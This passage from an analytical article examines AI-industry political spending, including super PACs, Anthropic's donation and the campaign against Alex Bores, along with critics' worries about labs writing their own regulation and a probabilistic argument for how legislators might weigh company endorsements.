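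Election spending is larger and more lopsided. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It supports one national framework instead of differing state laws. It says it raised $125 million in 2025. Its biggest backers were the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife gave $25 million that year. Meta had put another $65 million into its own committees by February 2026, mainly for state races.

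That month Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by a former Republican and a former Democratic congressman that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The two largest efforts for lighter or uniform rules had therefore started the election year with more than nine times that amount. Final campaign totals will be higher on both sides but incomplete, because nonprofits such as Public First Action, unlike super PACs, generally don't have to name their donors to the Federal Election Commission.

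Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. A committee tied to Public First Action spent $450,000 in his defence. Neither side's spending seems to have determined his opinions, since Hashim links to Bores as one of the critics of Anthropic's draft.

Brockman's political spending is hard to reconcile with the proposal he and Altman signed in November 2026, which called for labs to prove their safeguards before passing each capability threshold. A year earlier, he had been financing a committee that campaigned against the legislator who wrote one of the country's few frontier safety laws. Brockman could consistently say that he wants strict rules from the federal government and none from New York. That position would be more convincing if the committee had campaigned as hard for a strict federal law as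 it did against the state's.

### Supporters of regulation who distrust its authors

Karpf wants AI regulated and believes Amodei is sincere, but thinks executives shouldn't design the system. He asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs at the lab. If the lab's funders match those salaries, the evaluators will depend on the people they are checking. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books while earning large fees from Enron. Timothy Noah (2026) makes a similar argument in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, published in *The New Republic*. He calls Trump a fool for rejecting regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to supply the solution.

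Karpf also cites Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. Huang would agree that officials should use existing laws, but he might object to enforcing them as Khan suggests.

These critics are right about authorship, but lawmakers need technical knowledge, and the labs have most of it. Congress could hire more experts, and Commerce could pay evaluators from a common fund, as in Gujarat. A cheaper reform would be to require congressional offices to publish any bill text that a company sends them. Anthropic promised to rewrite its preemption clause only after outsiders had read it and found the problem, which took them about three days.

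If Anthropic is trying to capture its regulator, it has had little success so far. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, notes that Amodei's proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", and Congress has enacted none of them.

### What a motive can and can't tell a legislator

In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, endorsed international limits on them. It stood to profit from selling the substitutes. Governments agreed on limits the following year, and the ozone layer is now recovering. DuPont's motive was a good reason to read the proposal carefully, but it had no bearing on whether the gases destroyed ozone.

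Many of the arguments about AI regulation can be checked in the same way. Readers don't have to trust Amodei to see that a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, or trust Huang or Sacks to see that a fixed cost falls hardest on small firms.

Motive matters more when legislators have to take a company's word, for example about what an unreleased model can do. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill has a 50% chance of being good. If the bill suits a company either way, so that the company would endorse it 90% of the time if it were good and 60% of the time if it were bad, an endorsement should raise her confidence that the bill is good only to 60%. If the bill would cost the company so much that it would endorse a good one 30% of the time and a bad one 3% of the time, an endorsement should raise her confidence to about 91%.

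By that reasoning, legislators should give most weight to what executives concede against their own interests. Amodei made such a concession when he asked for a threshold low enough to cover his own models. Huang made another when he said that labs which can't contain their experiments should close. Those labs are among his best customers.
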